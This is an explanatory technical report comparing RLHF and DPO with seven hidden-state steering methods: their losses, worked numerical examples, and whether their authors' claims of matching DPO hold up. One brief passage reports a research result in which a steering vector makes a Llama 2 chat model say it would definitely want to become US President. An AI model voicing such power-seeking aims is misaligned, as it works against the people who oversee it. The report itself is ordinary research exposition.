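# Whether hidden-state preference alignment methods match RLHF and DPO

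## RLHF, DPO and the hidden states of a language model

Preference alignment is the stage of training in which a language model that already writes fluent text learns to write the responses people prefer. The two best-known methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO). Both adjust the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, until its outputs fit a collection of human judgements. Since 2023 several research groups have tried changing the model's hidden states, the vectors it computes on the way from prompt to output, or training the model to reproduce hidden states that they have changed. These groups report results equal to or better than those of RLHF and DPO, often with fewer resources. To judge these reports, a reader needs to know something about what each approach optimises and which settings a researcher can get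 wrong.

### From prompt to token probabilities

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first replaces each token of the prompt with a vector, the token's embedding, which then goes through a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention layer brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token's vector separately. GPT-3, the OpenAI model behind much of the early work on RLHF, has 96 blocks.

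No layer overwrites the vector. As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe it in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a layer reads the vector through a linear projection, computes something from it and adds the result back in. The running total is the residual stream. Leaving out a normalisation step, the stream for one token after block $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell$$

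so $h_\ell$ is the embedding plus everything that the blocks up to $\ell$ have added. This $h_\ell$ is the token's hidden state at layer $\ell$. It has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

After the final block, one more matrix converts the last token's hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The model draws a token, appends it to the text and runs again. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ gives the probability of the whole response, $\pi(y \mid x)$. Researchers usually work with its logarithm, which is the sum of the tokens' log probabilities.

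The additive design helps explain why editing a hidden state can work. Elhage and colleagues point out that information in the stream stays there unless a later layer removes it. A vector added at a middle layer therefore reaches later layers just as an earlier layer's output would. They also calculate that halfway up a 50-layer model, the MLP neurons in the layers below outnumber the stream's dimensions by about 100 to one. Many features must therefore share the same dimensions, and a vector meant to change one feature may well disturb others.

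### RLHF in three steps

The usual template for RLHF comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022). The researchers, working at OpenAI with about 40 hired labellers, turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT.

The researchers began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Labellers wrote good responses to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those responses. SFT requires someone to write each response in full. Comparing two finished responses is often easier, and the rest of the pipeline uses comparisons.

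For the second step, labellers ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, over some 33,000 prompts. Each ranking breaks down into preference pairs: a prompt with a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. From these pairs the researchers trained a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, $r(x,y)$. They built it from the SFT model by removing the final layer that produces token scores and training the network to output that number instead. The link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons:

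$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A response that leads by one point of reward wins 73% of the time, and one that leads by three points wins 95% of the time. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability over the pairs that labellers actually produced:

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

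Only differences in reward count, so adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing. DPO later exploits exactly this property.

Reward models predict human preferences only roughly. Ouyang and colleagues tested theirs on held-out groups of labellers and found that the models predicted these labellers' choices with 69.6% accuracy. Labellers agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time.

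The third step is reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the SFT model. The KL divergence is the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over responses generated by the new model $\pi$. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities diverge. The coefficient $\beta$ controls the strength of the KL penalty. Without this penalty, the model could drift toward unusual text that the reward model scores too highly, because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data. The penalty also keeps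 the model from collapsing onto a few high-reward answers.

The customary algorithm for this step is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO needs an additional network, the value function, that predicts how much reward to expect. The gap between the reward received and the reward expected is the advantage, $A$. PPO makes choices with a positive advantage more likely and choices with a negative one less likely, but it limits how far one round of updates can go. If $\rho$ is the ratio of a choice's new probability to its old one, PPO maximises the average of

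$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A\big)$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, raising the probability of a good choice beyond 1.2 times its old value does not increase the objective any further in that round. Schulman and colleagues tested this clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with no clipping or penalty.

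Clipping limits how far each update moves the model from its most recent version, while the KL penalty limits its total drift from the SFT model. A PPO run involves four networks (the model in training, the reference model, the reward model and the value function) and generates text throughout. It therefore takes a lot of compute and has many settings that can be chosen badly.

### DPO: the same objective without the reward model

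Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the same objective and showed that a researcher can skip both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their argument begins with a known result. For any reward function, the model that maximises reward minus the KL penalty is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \cdot \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

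The best model takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows with reward. The term $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Computing it would mean adding up every possible response, which is hopeless in practice. But the formula also runs backwards. Write $\Delta^*(y)$ for the log-ratio of a response, which is the logarithm of $\pi^*(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

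$$r(x,y) = \beta\, \Delta^*(y) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels. What remains contains nothing but probabilities that the two models can compute. Putting the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$ turns $\Delta^*$ into $\Delta_\theta$, and applying the reward model's loss then gives the DPO loss:

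$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\beta\,[\Delta_\theta(y_w) - \Delta_\theta(y_l)])\big]$$

DPO has no separate KL term. The constraint enters implicitly through the reference model, according to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025). This is normally the SFT model. If there is no SFT model, Rafailov and colleagues first make one by fine-tuning on the preferred responses. Because the reference model never changes, a researcher can compute its log-probabilities once and store them, which cuts peak memory by about half, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

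A single preference pair shows how the loss behaves. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the reference model gives the preferred response a log-probability of −20 and the rejected response −18, so it favors the rejected response. The table shows the starting point and two possible outcomes of training.

| State of the model | Log-probability, preferred | Log-probability, rejected | Value inside $\sigma$ | Loss |
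|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start (same as reference) | −20 | −18 | 0.1 × (0 − 0) = 0 | 0.693 |
| Outcome A | −18 | −22 | 0.1 × (2 − (−4)) = 0.6 | 0.437 |
| Outcome B | −23 | −27 | 0.1 × (−3 − (−9)) = 0.6 | 0.437 |

At the start, both log-ratios are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, whatever probabilities the reference model assigns to the two responses. In outcome A, the log-ratio has risen by two for the preferred response and fallen by four for the rejected one. The implied probability that a labeller picks the preferred response is now $\sigma(0.6)$, or 65%, and the loss has fallen. The DPO gradient weights each pair by the implied probability of the wrong choice, which has dropped here from 0.50 to 0.35, so pairs that the model already orders correctly count for less.

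Outcome B has the same loss, even though the preferred response is now about twenty times less likely than at the start, because the probability of the rejected response fell further. Lambert's *Lecture 6*, from an accompanying course, shows the log-probability of preferred responses drifting down in an actual DPO run on a one-billion-parameter model. A falling loss on preference pairs therefore does not guarantee that the model has become more likely to write the preferred response.

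In the same example, the two log-ratios must move six units apart to bring the loss to 0.437 when $\beta$ is 0.1, but only 1.2 units apart when $\beta$ is 0.5. A smaller $\beta$ therefore lets the model move further from the reference model, with a greater risk of overfitting the preference data. The best value depends on the model and the data, so DPO can look worse than it is when $\beta$ is poorly chosen.

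Although DPO and PPO share an objective, their results can differ. PPO learns from responses that the model writes during training, while basic DPO learns from a fixed set of response pairs, many written by other models. In 2023 experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, DPO did at least as well as PPO on models of up to six billion parameters. Lambert cites several later comparisons in which reinforcement learning did slightly better, and elsewhere calls DPO "a path to a good/solid model, but not to the best model". A method that matches DPO may therefore not match well-run PPO.

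### LoRA

Fine-tuning every weight of a large model takes a great deal of memory, mainly because the usual optimisers store extra numbers for each weight they update. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, avoids most of this. It freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ and learns only a correction, which it writes as the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ is a $d$ by $d$ matrix, then $B$ is $d$ by $r$ and $A$ is $r$ by $d$, where the researcher chooses a small rank $r$. Each thin matrix has $rd$ entries, so the adapter has $2rd$ trainable parameters in place of $d^2$. For matrices that are not square, *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the general count, $r(n_{\text{in}} + n_{\text{out}})$. With $d = 4096$ and $r = 8$, the adapter has 65,536 parameters, or 0.4% of the full matrix's 16.8 million. On GPT-3,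 Hu and colleagues cut training memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. With rank 4 on two of the attention matrices, the file saved for each task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

DPO and hidden-state methods both use LoRA for these savings. LoRA also lets one set of stored weights serve as both the model in training and the frozen model, because $B$ starts at zero, so the adapted model begins as an exact copy of the original, and switching the adapter off restores the original. DPO needs the frozen model's log-probabilities whenever that model is its reference, and a method that trains towards new hidden states needs the frozen model's hidden states as a starting point. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Preferences through Representation Engineering*, used rank 16 for their DPO baseline and rank 8 for the final stage of their own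 hidden-state method. Small adapters are therefore not unique to hidden-state methods, and a comparison of trainable parameters means little unless DPO also used LoRA.

LoRA need not weaken a baseline if the researcher sets it up well. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to work by the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that LoRA can match full fine-tuning with about 67% of the compute. Thinking Machines' *lora primer* adds that LoRA typically needs a learning rate about ten times higher than full fine-tuning, and that people often forget to raise it. Adapters on the attention matrices alone also do worse than adapters on all the weight matrices. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different structure, so models with equal scores can still differ.

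### Losses on outputs and targets for activations

RLHF and DPO both evaluate a model by its output. RLHF uses a score for a finished response, and DPO uses the probabilities the model assigns to two given responses. Both methods change the hidden states by changing the weights that produce them, but neither loss specifies what the hidden states should be. Two models with quite different hidden states have the same DPO loss if their output probabilities are the same.

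Hidden-state methods work directly on the vectors. In the simplest form, a researcher picks a layer and replaces its hidden state $h$ with $h + \alpha v$ while the model runs, leaving the weights unchanged. Here $v$ is a direction associated with preferred behaviour, and $\alpha$, the steering strength, sets the size of the shift. Another form uses $h + \alpha v$ as a training target. Liu and colleagues, for example, train a LoRA adapter to reduce the distance between the model's hidden states and the shifted ones. The output probabilities then change only because the later layers receive different input.

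In that second form, the final loss can fall to zero even if no one has measured whether people like the resulting text. Whether they do depends on whether $v$ captures what made the preferred responses better, and on whether the later layers still produce sensible text from the shifted vectors. The loss also contains no KL penalty on the outputs, so limiting how far the model moves from its original behavior, which $\beta$ controls in RLHF and DPO, depends largely on the choice of $\alpha$.

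## How the hidden-state methods work and what they claim

This report compares seven methods with RLHF and DPO: RAHF, PaLRS, RE-Control, Pref-CTRL, BiPO, LoReFT and CAST. All of them shift hidden states, but they find the shift in different ways. Only RAHF builds the shift into the model's weights, while the other six apply it each time the model runs. The RAHF and RE-Control papers compare their methods favourably with both PPO and DPO. The PaLRS, Pref-CTRL and CAST papers claim to match, rival or beat DPO but include no PPO baseline. The original BiPO and LoReFT papers make no claims about PPO or DPO, but both methods are included here because later researchers ran them alongside DPO.

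### Training an adapter to reproduce shifted activations

RAHF (representation alignment from human feedback) is a three-stage procedure in which Liu and colleagues train a model to reproduce hidden states that they have pushed in a preferred direction. The work dates from 2023 and appeared at the ACL conference in 2024.

The first stage teaches a model what people prefer. Liu and colleagues consider this necessary because a model with only pre-training or simple fine-tuning may have no clear internal pattern for "preferred" that a researcher could identify. They offer two ways to do this.

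The single-model variant, RAHF-SCIT, relies on a pair of contrasting instructions. One opens with "You are a good, respectful and honest assistant", and the other describes a bad, disrespectful and dishonest one. During training, preferred responses follow the good instruction and rejected responses follow the bad one. Let $P^+$ be the log-probability of a response under its matching instruction and $P^-$ its log-probability under the opposite instruction. The loss is

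$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SCIT}} = -\sum \left[ P^+ + \log \frac{e^{P^+}}{e^{P^+} + e^{P^-}} \right]$$

The first term is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The second is $\log \sigma(P^+ - P^-)$, which has the same form as the reward-model and DPO losses but compares one response under two instructions instead of two responses to one prompt. Liu and colleagues used only the second term in their experiments.

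The other variant, RAHF-Dual, uses SFT to train two copies of the model, one on the preferred responses and the other on the rejected responses.

The second stage measures how preferred and dispreferred behaviour differ inside the network. The researchers take a prompt and a response, put the good instruction in front and record the hidden states at layer $\ell$. Then they do the same with the bad instruction. In RAHF-SCIT one model processes both versions. In RAHF-Dual the good instruction goes to the model that learned from preferred responses and the bad instruction to its counterpart. Subtracting gives the difference vector:

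$$v_\ell = h_\ell^{+} - h_\ell^{-}$$

Because the response is the same both times, its tokens line up and the subtraction can be done token by token. Every token of every training example therefore gets its own difference vector, rather than all of them sharing one fixed steering vector.

In the third stage, the researchers return to the base model and train a LoRA adapter to reproduce its shifted hidden states:

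$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \big\| h_\ell^{\text{LoRA}} - (h_\ell^{\text{base}} + \alpha v_\ell) \big\|$$

They apply this at every second layer between layers 10 and 20 of a 32-layer model, with $\alpha$ set to 5. For RAHF-Dual they use only the first 64 tokens of each response, because the effect of the instruction fades as the response goes on.

An $\alpha$ of 5 sets a target well outside the values the first stage produced. Suppose one entry of the hidden state is 0.4 in the base model, 0.7 under the good instruction and 0.5 under the bad one. The difference is 0.2, so the target is 0.4 + 5 × 0.2 = 1.4, twice the value under the good instruction. Liu and colleagues intend this, because they want the final model to move in an "even better direction" than a model that simply imitates preferred responses.

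Once the adapter is trained, RAHF no longer needs the instructions, the helper models or the difference vectors. The result is an ordinary language model with a LoRA adapter, and nothing modifies its hidden states during generation. RAHF therefore changes weights, just as DPO with LoRA does. It also begins with ordinary preference fine-tuning, and the "good guy" in RAHF-Dual is just an SFT model. The pipeline resembles distillation, in which a small or fresh model learns to copy a teacher, except that the teachers here supply internal activations and the student is trained to overshoot them.

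Liu and colleagues claim that RAHF outperformed both RLHF and methods without reinforcement learning, DPO among them, in human and automated evaluations.

### Adding an average difference while the model runs

*Toward Preference-aligned Large Language Models via Residual-based Model Steering* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2025) introduces PaLRS, a method that keeps the subtraction but involves no training. The paper appeared at the IJCAI conference in 2026.

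They begin with 100 preference pairs. They pass each response through the model without its question and read the hidden states at the formatting tokens that come after the text and mark the start of the model's turn. By then the model has processed the whole response. For each such token position $i$ and each layer $\ell$, they average the hidden states over the preferred responses, average them over the rejected responses, and subtract:

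$$r_{i,\ell} = \mu_{i,\ell}^{(+)} - \mu_{i,\ell}^{(-)}$$

Averaging removes much of what is specific to a single pair and leaves one candidate direction for each combination of position and layer. La Cava and Tagarelli consider only layers between 30% and 90% of the model's depth. They argue that early layers mostly handle surface structure, while the last layers bias the output without changing the processing that leads to it.

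The method then picks the candidate $r$ that extends furthest in the direction of $\mu_\ell^{(+)}$, the average hidden state of the preferred responses at layer $\ell$ over all the chosen positions. The paper treats two forms of this rule as equal: the length of the projection, $r \cdot \mu / \|\mu\|$, and the plain dot product, $r \cdot \mu$. The two forms pick the same candidate within a single layer but can disagree across layers, because the dot product favours layers whose average hidden state is long. Anyone who re-implements the method has to decide which form to use.

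Finally, they stretch or shrink the chosen direction until it is as long as $\mu_\ell^{(+)}$ and add it to the hidden state of every token at that one layer:

$$h' = h + \alpha \hat{r}$$

With this scaling, an $\alpha$ of 1 adds a vector as long as the average hidden state, which is a large disturbance. RAHF multiplies a raw difference by 5, while PaLRS multiplies a rescaled difference by a number usually below 1. The two values of $\alpha$ have different units, so comparing them doesn't show which method intervenes more strongly.

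The preference pairs come from one mathematics dataset and one code dataset. La Cava and Tagarelli chose these domains because graders can usually tell unambiguously whether an answer is right. "Preferred" therefore means something close to "correct", which is much narrower than the mix of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness in Liu and colleagues' instructions. Each domain has its own vector, which a user can switch on or off.

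La Cava and Tagarelli call models with PaLRS "a safer and consistently superior alternative" to models trained with DPO or SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model. They did not train an RLHF model for comparison.

### Climbing a value function at every token

A fixed vector shifts every token the same way, whatever the model has written so far. *Aligning Large Language Models with Representation Editing* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) objects to this and proposes RE-Control, which computes a new shift for each token.

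The idea comes from control theory, the mathematics of steering a system that changes over time. Kong and colleagues treat a language model as such a system. Its state $s_t$ consists of the last layer's hidden state, $o_t$, and the keys and values that the attention layers have stored for earlier tokens. Each new token moves the system to its next state. An ordinary language model has no control signal, so they add one, $u_t$, which shifts the state before the model draws a token.

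To know where to steer, they need an estimate of how well a half-written response will turn out. They take prompts from a training set, let the unmodified model write several responses to each, and score every finished response with a reward model. A small neural network of two or three layers, the value network $V_\phi$, then learns to predict that score from the hidden state at any point along the way. Its loss is

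$$\mathcal{L}_{V} = \sum_t \big( V_\phi(s_t) - v_t \big)^2, \qquad v_t = \begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{at the last token} \\ V_\phi(s_{t+1}) & \text{at every other token} \end{cases}$$

The reward arrives only when the response is complete. At the last token, the network learns to predict that reward. At each earlier token, it learns to match its own prediction for the next token. Each update holds the target $v_t$ fixed and moves only the network's prediction toward it. If half of the continuations from a state receive a reward of 2 and the other half receive 6, the value of that state settles near 4.

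During generation the control signal starts at zero and climbs the value function:

$$u_t \leftarrow u_t + \alpha \nabla V_\phi(s_t + u_t)$$

RE-Control shifts the hidden state in $n$ steps, each along the value network's gradient, the direction in which the predicted reward rises fastest. The model then draws its next token from the shifted state, and the process repeats. The value network is nonlinear, so the direction depends on what the model has written. If the network were linear, its gradient would be the same everywhere and RE-Control would reduce to adding a fixed steering vector.

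Kong and colleagues' formal objective is to maximise the expected reward minus a penalty on the squared size of the control signals. The penalty serves a similar purpose to the KL term in RLHF, but in practice they drop it and limit the shift by taking a few small steps. Staying close to the original state also matters because the value network was trained only on states that the uncontrolled model reached, so its predictions become less reliable as the control signal grows.

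The control signal could act on any part of the state, but in the experiments it acts only on the last layer's hidden state. That choice has a consequence that follows from their own equation for drawing a token:

$$y_t \sim \text{softmax}\big(W(o_t + u_t)\big)$$

Since $W$ is a matrix, adding $u_t$ to the hidden state is the same as adding $W u_t$ to the token scores. No later layer processes the shifted vector, and the shift affects the next step of generation only through the token it helped select. The version Kong and colleagues tested is therefore a learned way to reweight next-token probabilities. They suggest that editing activations may be more flexible than changing token probabilities, but that argument applies to a version that also edits the stored keys and values, which they leave to future work.

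RE-Control needs a reward model, as RLHF does, and a value function, as PPO does. Kong and colleagues used a reward model that others had already trained on preference pairs. Unlike RLHF, RE-Control doesn't update the language model with reinforcement learning. Kong and colleagues compare it with PPO and DPO and call it "a competitive alternative to fine-tuning methods".

Ashrafi, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi (2026), in *Pref-CTRL*, which they presented at the ACL conference, leave the generation procedure alone and change how the value network learns. RE-Control fits the network to the scores of single responses. Human preference data, however, consist of comparisons, and Ashrafi and colleagues want the network to learn from those as well. They add two terms to the loss:

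$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = -\log \sigma\big(V_\phi(s^{w}) - V_\phi(s^{l})\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} = \big(V_\phi(s^{\text{gen}}) - V_\phi(s^{w})\big)^2$$

Here $s^w$ and $s^l$ are the model's final states after it reads the preferred and the rejected response, and $s^{\text{gen}}$ is its final state after it writes its own response. The margin loss is the Bradley-Terry loss that trains an RLHF reward model, with the value network replacing the reward model.

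On its own, the margin loss can spread the values too far apart. Gradient ascent may then reach high predicted values that do not correspond to better text. The regularising loss counters this by keeping the value of the model's own response close to that of the preferred one. But it conflicts with RE-Control's original loss when the reward model gives the generated response a low score, because the original loss pulls that response's value down while the regularising loss pulls it towards the preferred response's value. Ashrafi and colleagues add the three losses without weights, so the balance between them depends on the scale of the rewards.

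In their conclusion, Ashrafi and colleagues say that Pref-CTRL matches a strong fine-tuned baseline such as DPO. They are more careful elsewhere in the paper, where they include DPO in the main results "for distant comparison only" and write that their models' performance was close to DPO's.

### Learning the edit from the model's outputs

RAHF and PaLRS both measure a difference in activations while a model reads text, and assume that shifting the model's activations by that difference will make it write that kind of text. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, found cases where this assumption fails. They examined contrastive activation addition, an earlier method that computes its steering vector from multiple-choice questions. The method appends the letter of one answer to each question, then the letter of the other, and averages the difference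 between the hidden states at the letter across the questions.

In one test question, Cao and colleagues asked a Llama 2 chat model whether to keep quiet about buried gold or tell the authorities. They appended the letter for keeping quiet, added the vector for wealth-seeking and let the model continue, but it still recommended honesty. The hidden state at the letter therefore did not represent an inclination to take the gold. PaLRS uses whole responses instead of single letters, which may lessen the problem, but its direction also comes from text supplied to the model.

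Their remedy, bi-directional preference optimization (BiPO), makes the steering vector itself trainable and judges it by its effect on the output. Each training example has a question $x$, a response $y_T$ that shows the target behaviour and a response $y_O$ that shows the opposite. Write $\pi_v$ for the model with vector $v$ added to the hidden state of every token at one layer, and let $\Delta_v(y)$ be the logarithm of $\pi_v(y \mid x)/\pi(y \mid x)$. The loss is

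$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BiPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(d\beta\,[\Delta_{dv}(y_T) - \Delta_{dv}(y_O)]\big)\big]$$

With $d = 1$ this is the DPO loss, except that training adjusts a vector and keeps the weights fixed. The reference model is the same network without the vector. Training starts from $v = 0$, so the loss begins at $\log 2$, as in DPO.

The method is called "bi-directional" because of the factor $d$, which the algorithm randomly sets to 1 or −1 for each batch. When $d$ is −1, the model runs with $-v$, and the loss falls when the opposite response becomes more likely. The trained vector should therefore work in both directions. Cao and colleagues asked the Llama 2 model whether it would want to become President of the United States. Without a vector, it answered that it would not personally aspire to the role. With twice the power-seeking vector, it answered that it definitely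 would want the job, and with minus twice the vector, it declined and emphasized the pressure and responsibility.

This design assumes that a behaviour and its opposite lie in exactly opposite directions. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) argues that, because the loss measures everything relative to the original model, training favours vectors that keep the likelihood of the target response near its original level. It therefore hypothesizes that BiPO will fail when someone wants a drastic change, and it cites evidence that BiPO works less well on production-sized models. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) nevertheless used BiPO vectors to make Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters more or less relationship-seeking, and got the strongest effects from the middle layers. It did not compare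 BiPO with DPO, so it is evidence only that the training is feasible at that size.

Cao and colleagues claim that BiPO produces more effective steering vectors than earlier methods. In their main experiments, they compare it with contrastive activation addition and a free-form variant of it, but not with DPO or RLHF.

A steering vector adds the same thing to every hidden state. *ReFT* (2024) introduced a more flexible edit, low-rank linear subspace representation finetuning (LoReFT), whose effect depends on the state it acts on:

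$$\Phi(h) = h + R^{\top}(Wh + b - Rh)$$

If the hidden state $h$ has $d$ entries, then $R$ and $W$ are $r$ by $d$ matrices with a small rank $r$, and $b$ has $r$ entries. The rows of $R$ are perpendicular unit vectors that define $r$ directions in the space of hidden states. The product $Rh$ gives the current position along these directions, and $Wh + b$ gives the target position. The edit subtracts the current position from the target, multiplies the result by $R^{\top}$, and adds it to $h$. This moves the state to the target position and changes it only along these $r$ directions.

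Suppose that $r = 1$ and that $Wh + b$ equals 5 for two tokens whose hidden states sit at 2 and 4 along the chosen direction. LoReFT adds 3 units to the first state and 1 unit to the second, while a steering vector would add the same amount to both. A steering vector is the special case of LoReFT in which $W = R$, so the terms $Wh$ and $Rh$ cancel and the edit adds $R^{\top} b$ to every state.

A LoReFT user chooses which layers and how many tokens at the beginning and end of the prompt to edit. LoReFT does not edit the tokens the model then generates, but the attention layers still use the edited prompt. A simpler variant, DiReFT, drops the perpendicularity requirement and the subtraction of $Rh$, which makes it close to LoRA applied to a hidden state instead of a weight matrix.

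Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative log-probability of the target response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LoReFT}} = -\sum_i \log p_\Phi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

This is the SFT loss. It has no term for rejected responses, so training LoReFT on preference pairs with it uses only the preferred response in each pair. *ReFT* claims that LoReFT, with far fewer trainable parameters, beats LoRA and other parameter-efficient fine-tuning methods on most of the tasks tested, including commonsense reasoning and instruction following. The claim does not involve RLHF or DPO. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) still treats a rank-4 version of LoReFT as a competitive baseline on AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods.

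The newest of the seven methods, causal activation state transition (CAST), combines a DPO-style loss with edits at a few chosen places. Zhang, Guo and colleagues published it in *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* in September 2026. It is unrelated to conditional activation steering, which has the same abbreviation and is one of Ashrafi and colleagues' baselines.

CAST works on attention heads. An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel, and each adds its own contribution to the residual stream. Some contributions favour the preferred response and others work against it. To find out which is which, Zhang and colleagues define a preference score $C(x)$, for example how much more probable the model finds a preferred summary than a rejected one. They then remove one component's contribution at a time and measure the change:

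$$\Delta_i(x) = C(x)_{\text{intact}} - C(x)_{\text{component } i \text{ removed}}$$

A positive $\Delta_i$ means that component $i$ supports the preference on that input, and a negative one means that it works against it. Components of both kinds often occur on the same input. One test question asks who owns Arsenal football club and comes with a text that names a false owner. The preferred behaviour is to answer from the text, and the model did so. Removing one attention layer lowered the preference score by 1.8, but removing another raised it by 6.8.

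Zhang and colleagues measure these effects on 300 inputs. They first scan whole attention layers, keep the four with the strongest effect on each side, and then test every head within those layers. On most tasks they select four heads from each end of the ranking. For summarisation they train controllers at 16 candidate heads separately, test each on 40 posts, and keep eight after a human review. The measurements show where the model's existing computation affects the preference, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this does not prove these are the best places to intervene.

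Each selected head receives a controller, which changes the head's output $h$ before it enters the residual stream:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha\, m\, g(h), \qquad g(h) = v \quad \text{or} \quad g(h) = \frac{BAh}{\sqrt{k}}$$

The controller $g$ is either a constant vector or a low-rank map of rank $k$, built from two thin matrices as in LoRA. The switch $m$ is 1 for tokens that the controller may edit and 0 for the rest. The controllers act either on every token or only on the prompt, in which case the edited prompt still influences everything the model writes. All controllers learn to promote the preferred response, including those at heads that originally worked against it.

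For the loss, let $s_\theta(y)$ be the score of a response with the controllers on and $s_0(y)$ its score with them off. Leaving out a small penalty on the size of the controllers' parameters, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CAST}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[(s_\theta(y_w) - s_0(y_w)) - (s_\theta(y_l) - s_0(y_l))]\big)\big]$$

This would be the DPO loss if $s$ were the log-probability of the whole response, but Zhang and colleagues use per-token averages instead. For film reviews and summaries, $s$ is the mean log-probability of the response's tokens. For questions with conflicting texts, it is the mean gap between the score of the response's token and that of the highest-scoring alternative. Suppose a controller raises the log-probability of a 20-token response from −40 to −30. The gain is 10 in DPO but 0.5 in CAST. Long responses therefore get no extra weight, and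 the same $\beta$ has a different effect in the two methods. Zhang and colleagues prove that their loss has the exact DPO form for a model defined by these scores, but they note that this is generally not the model that produces the text.

The CAST paper claims that its method reaches "DPO-competitive operating points" on all three tasks. An operating point is one configuration of the method, including its steering strength, so this is a weaker claim than saying CAST matches DPO in general. The paper also reports that controllers can improve a model already trained with DPO. It includes BiPO and LoReFT as baselines, so those two methods can also be compared with DPO.

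BiPO and CAST keep the form of the DPO objective. Their main change is to train a vector or a few controllers instead of the model's weights. BiPO also reverses the direction of the edit, and CAST also averages over tokens. Both compute their loss from the probabilities of a preferred and a rejected response, then backpropagate through the network to the edit. If either matches DPO on some task, that is evidence that a small edit in a good location can be as effective as a much larger change to the weights, but not that a preference objective on the outputs is unnecessary. Of the seven methods, only RAHF trains its final model on a loss that compares hidden states directly, and PaLRS uses no loss.

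| Method | What training changes | Loss | Edits during generation | Baseline that its authors claim to match, rival or beat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAHF | One or two helper models, then a LoRA adapter | Preference fine-tuning, then distance to shifted hidden states | None | PPO and DPO |
| PaLRS | Nothing | None | Fixed vector at one layer, every token | DPO and SimPO |
| RE-Control | A small value network | Squared error against the final reward, passed back token by token | New shift of the last hidden state at each token | PPO and DPO |
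| Pref-CTRL | A small value network | RE-Control's loss plus margin and regularising losses | Same as RE-Control | DPO |
| BiPO | One steering vector | DPO form, trained in both directions | Fixed vector at one layer, every token | Earlier steering vectors only |
| LoReFT | Low-rank edits at chosen layers | Cross-entropy on target responses | State-dependent edit of some prompt tokens | LoRA and similar methods only |
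| CAST | Controllers at a few attention heads | DPO form, with scores averaged per token | Edits at the prompt only or at every token | DPO |

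## What it takes to say that one method matches another

A researcher who writes that a hidden-state method "matches" DPO may have shown any of four things:

- A statistical test found no significant difference between the two methods.
- The difference lies within an equivalence margin, a limit fixed before the test, below which a difference is too small to matter.
- The new method scores at least as well as DPO on every metric.
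- The new method reaches the same reward as DPO at the same KL divergence from the starting model.

Each claim needs its own evidence because one can be true while the others are false. The most common mistake is to treat a difference that is not statistically significant as proof that the methods match.

### No significant difference and no important difference

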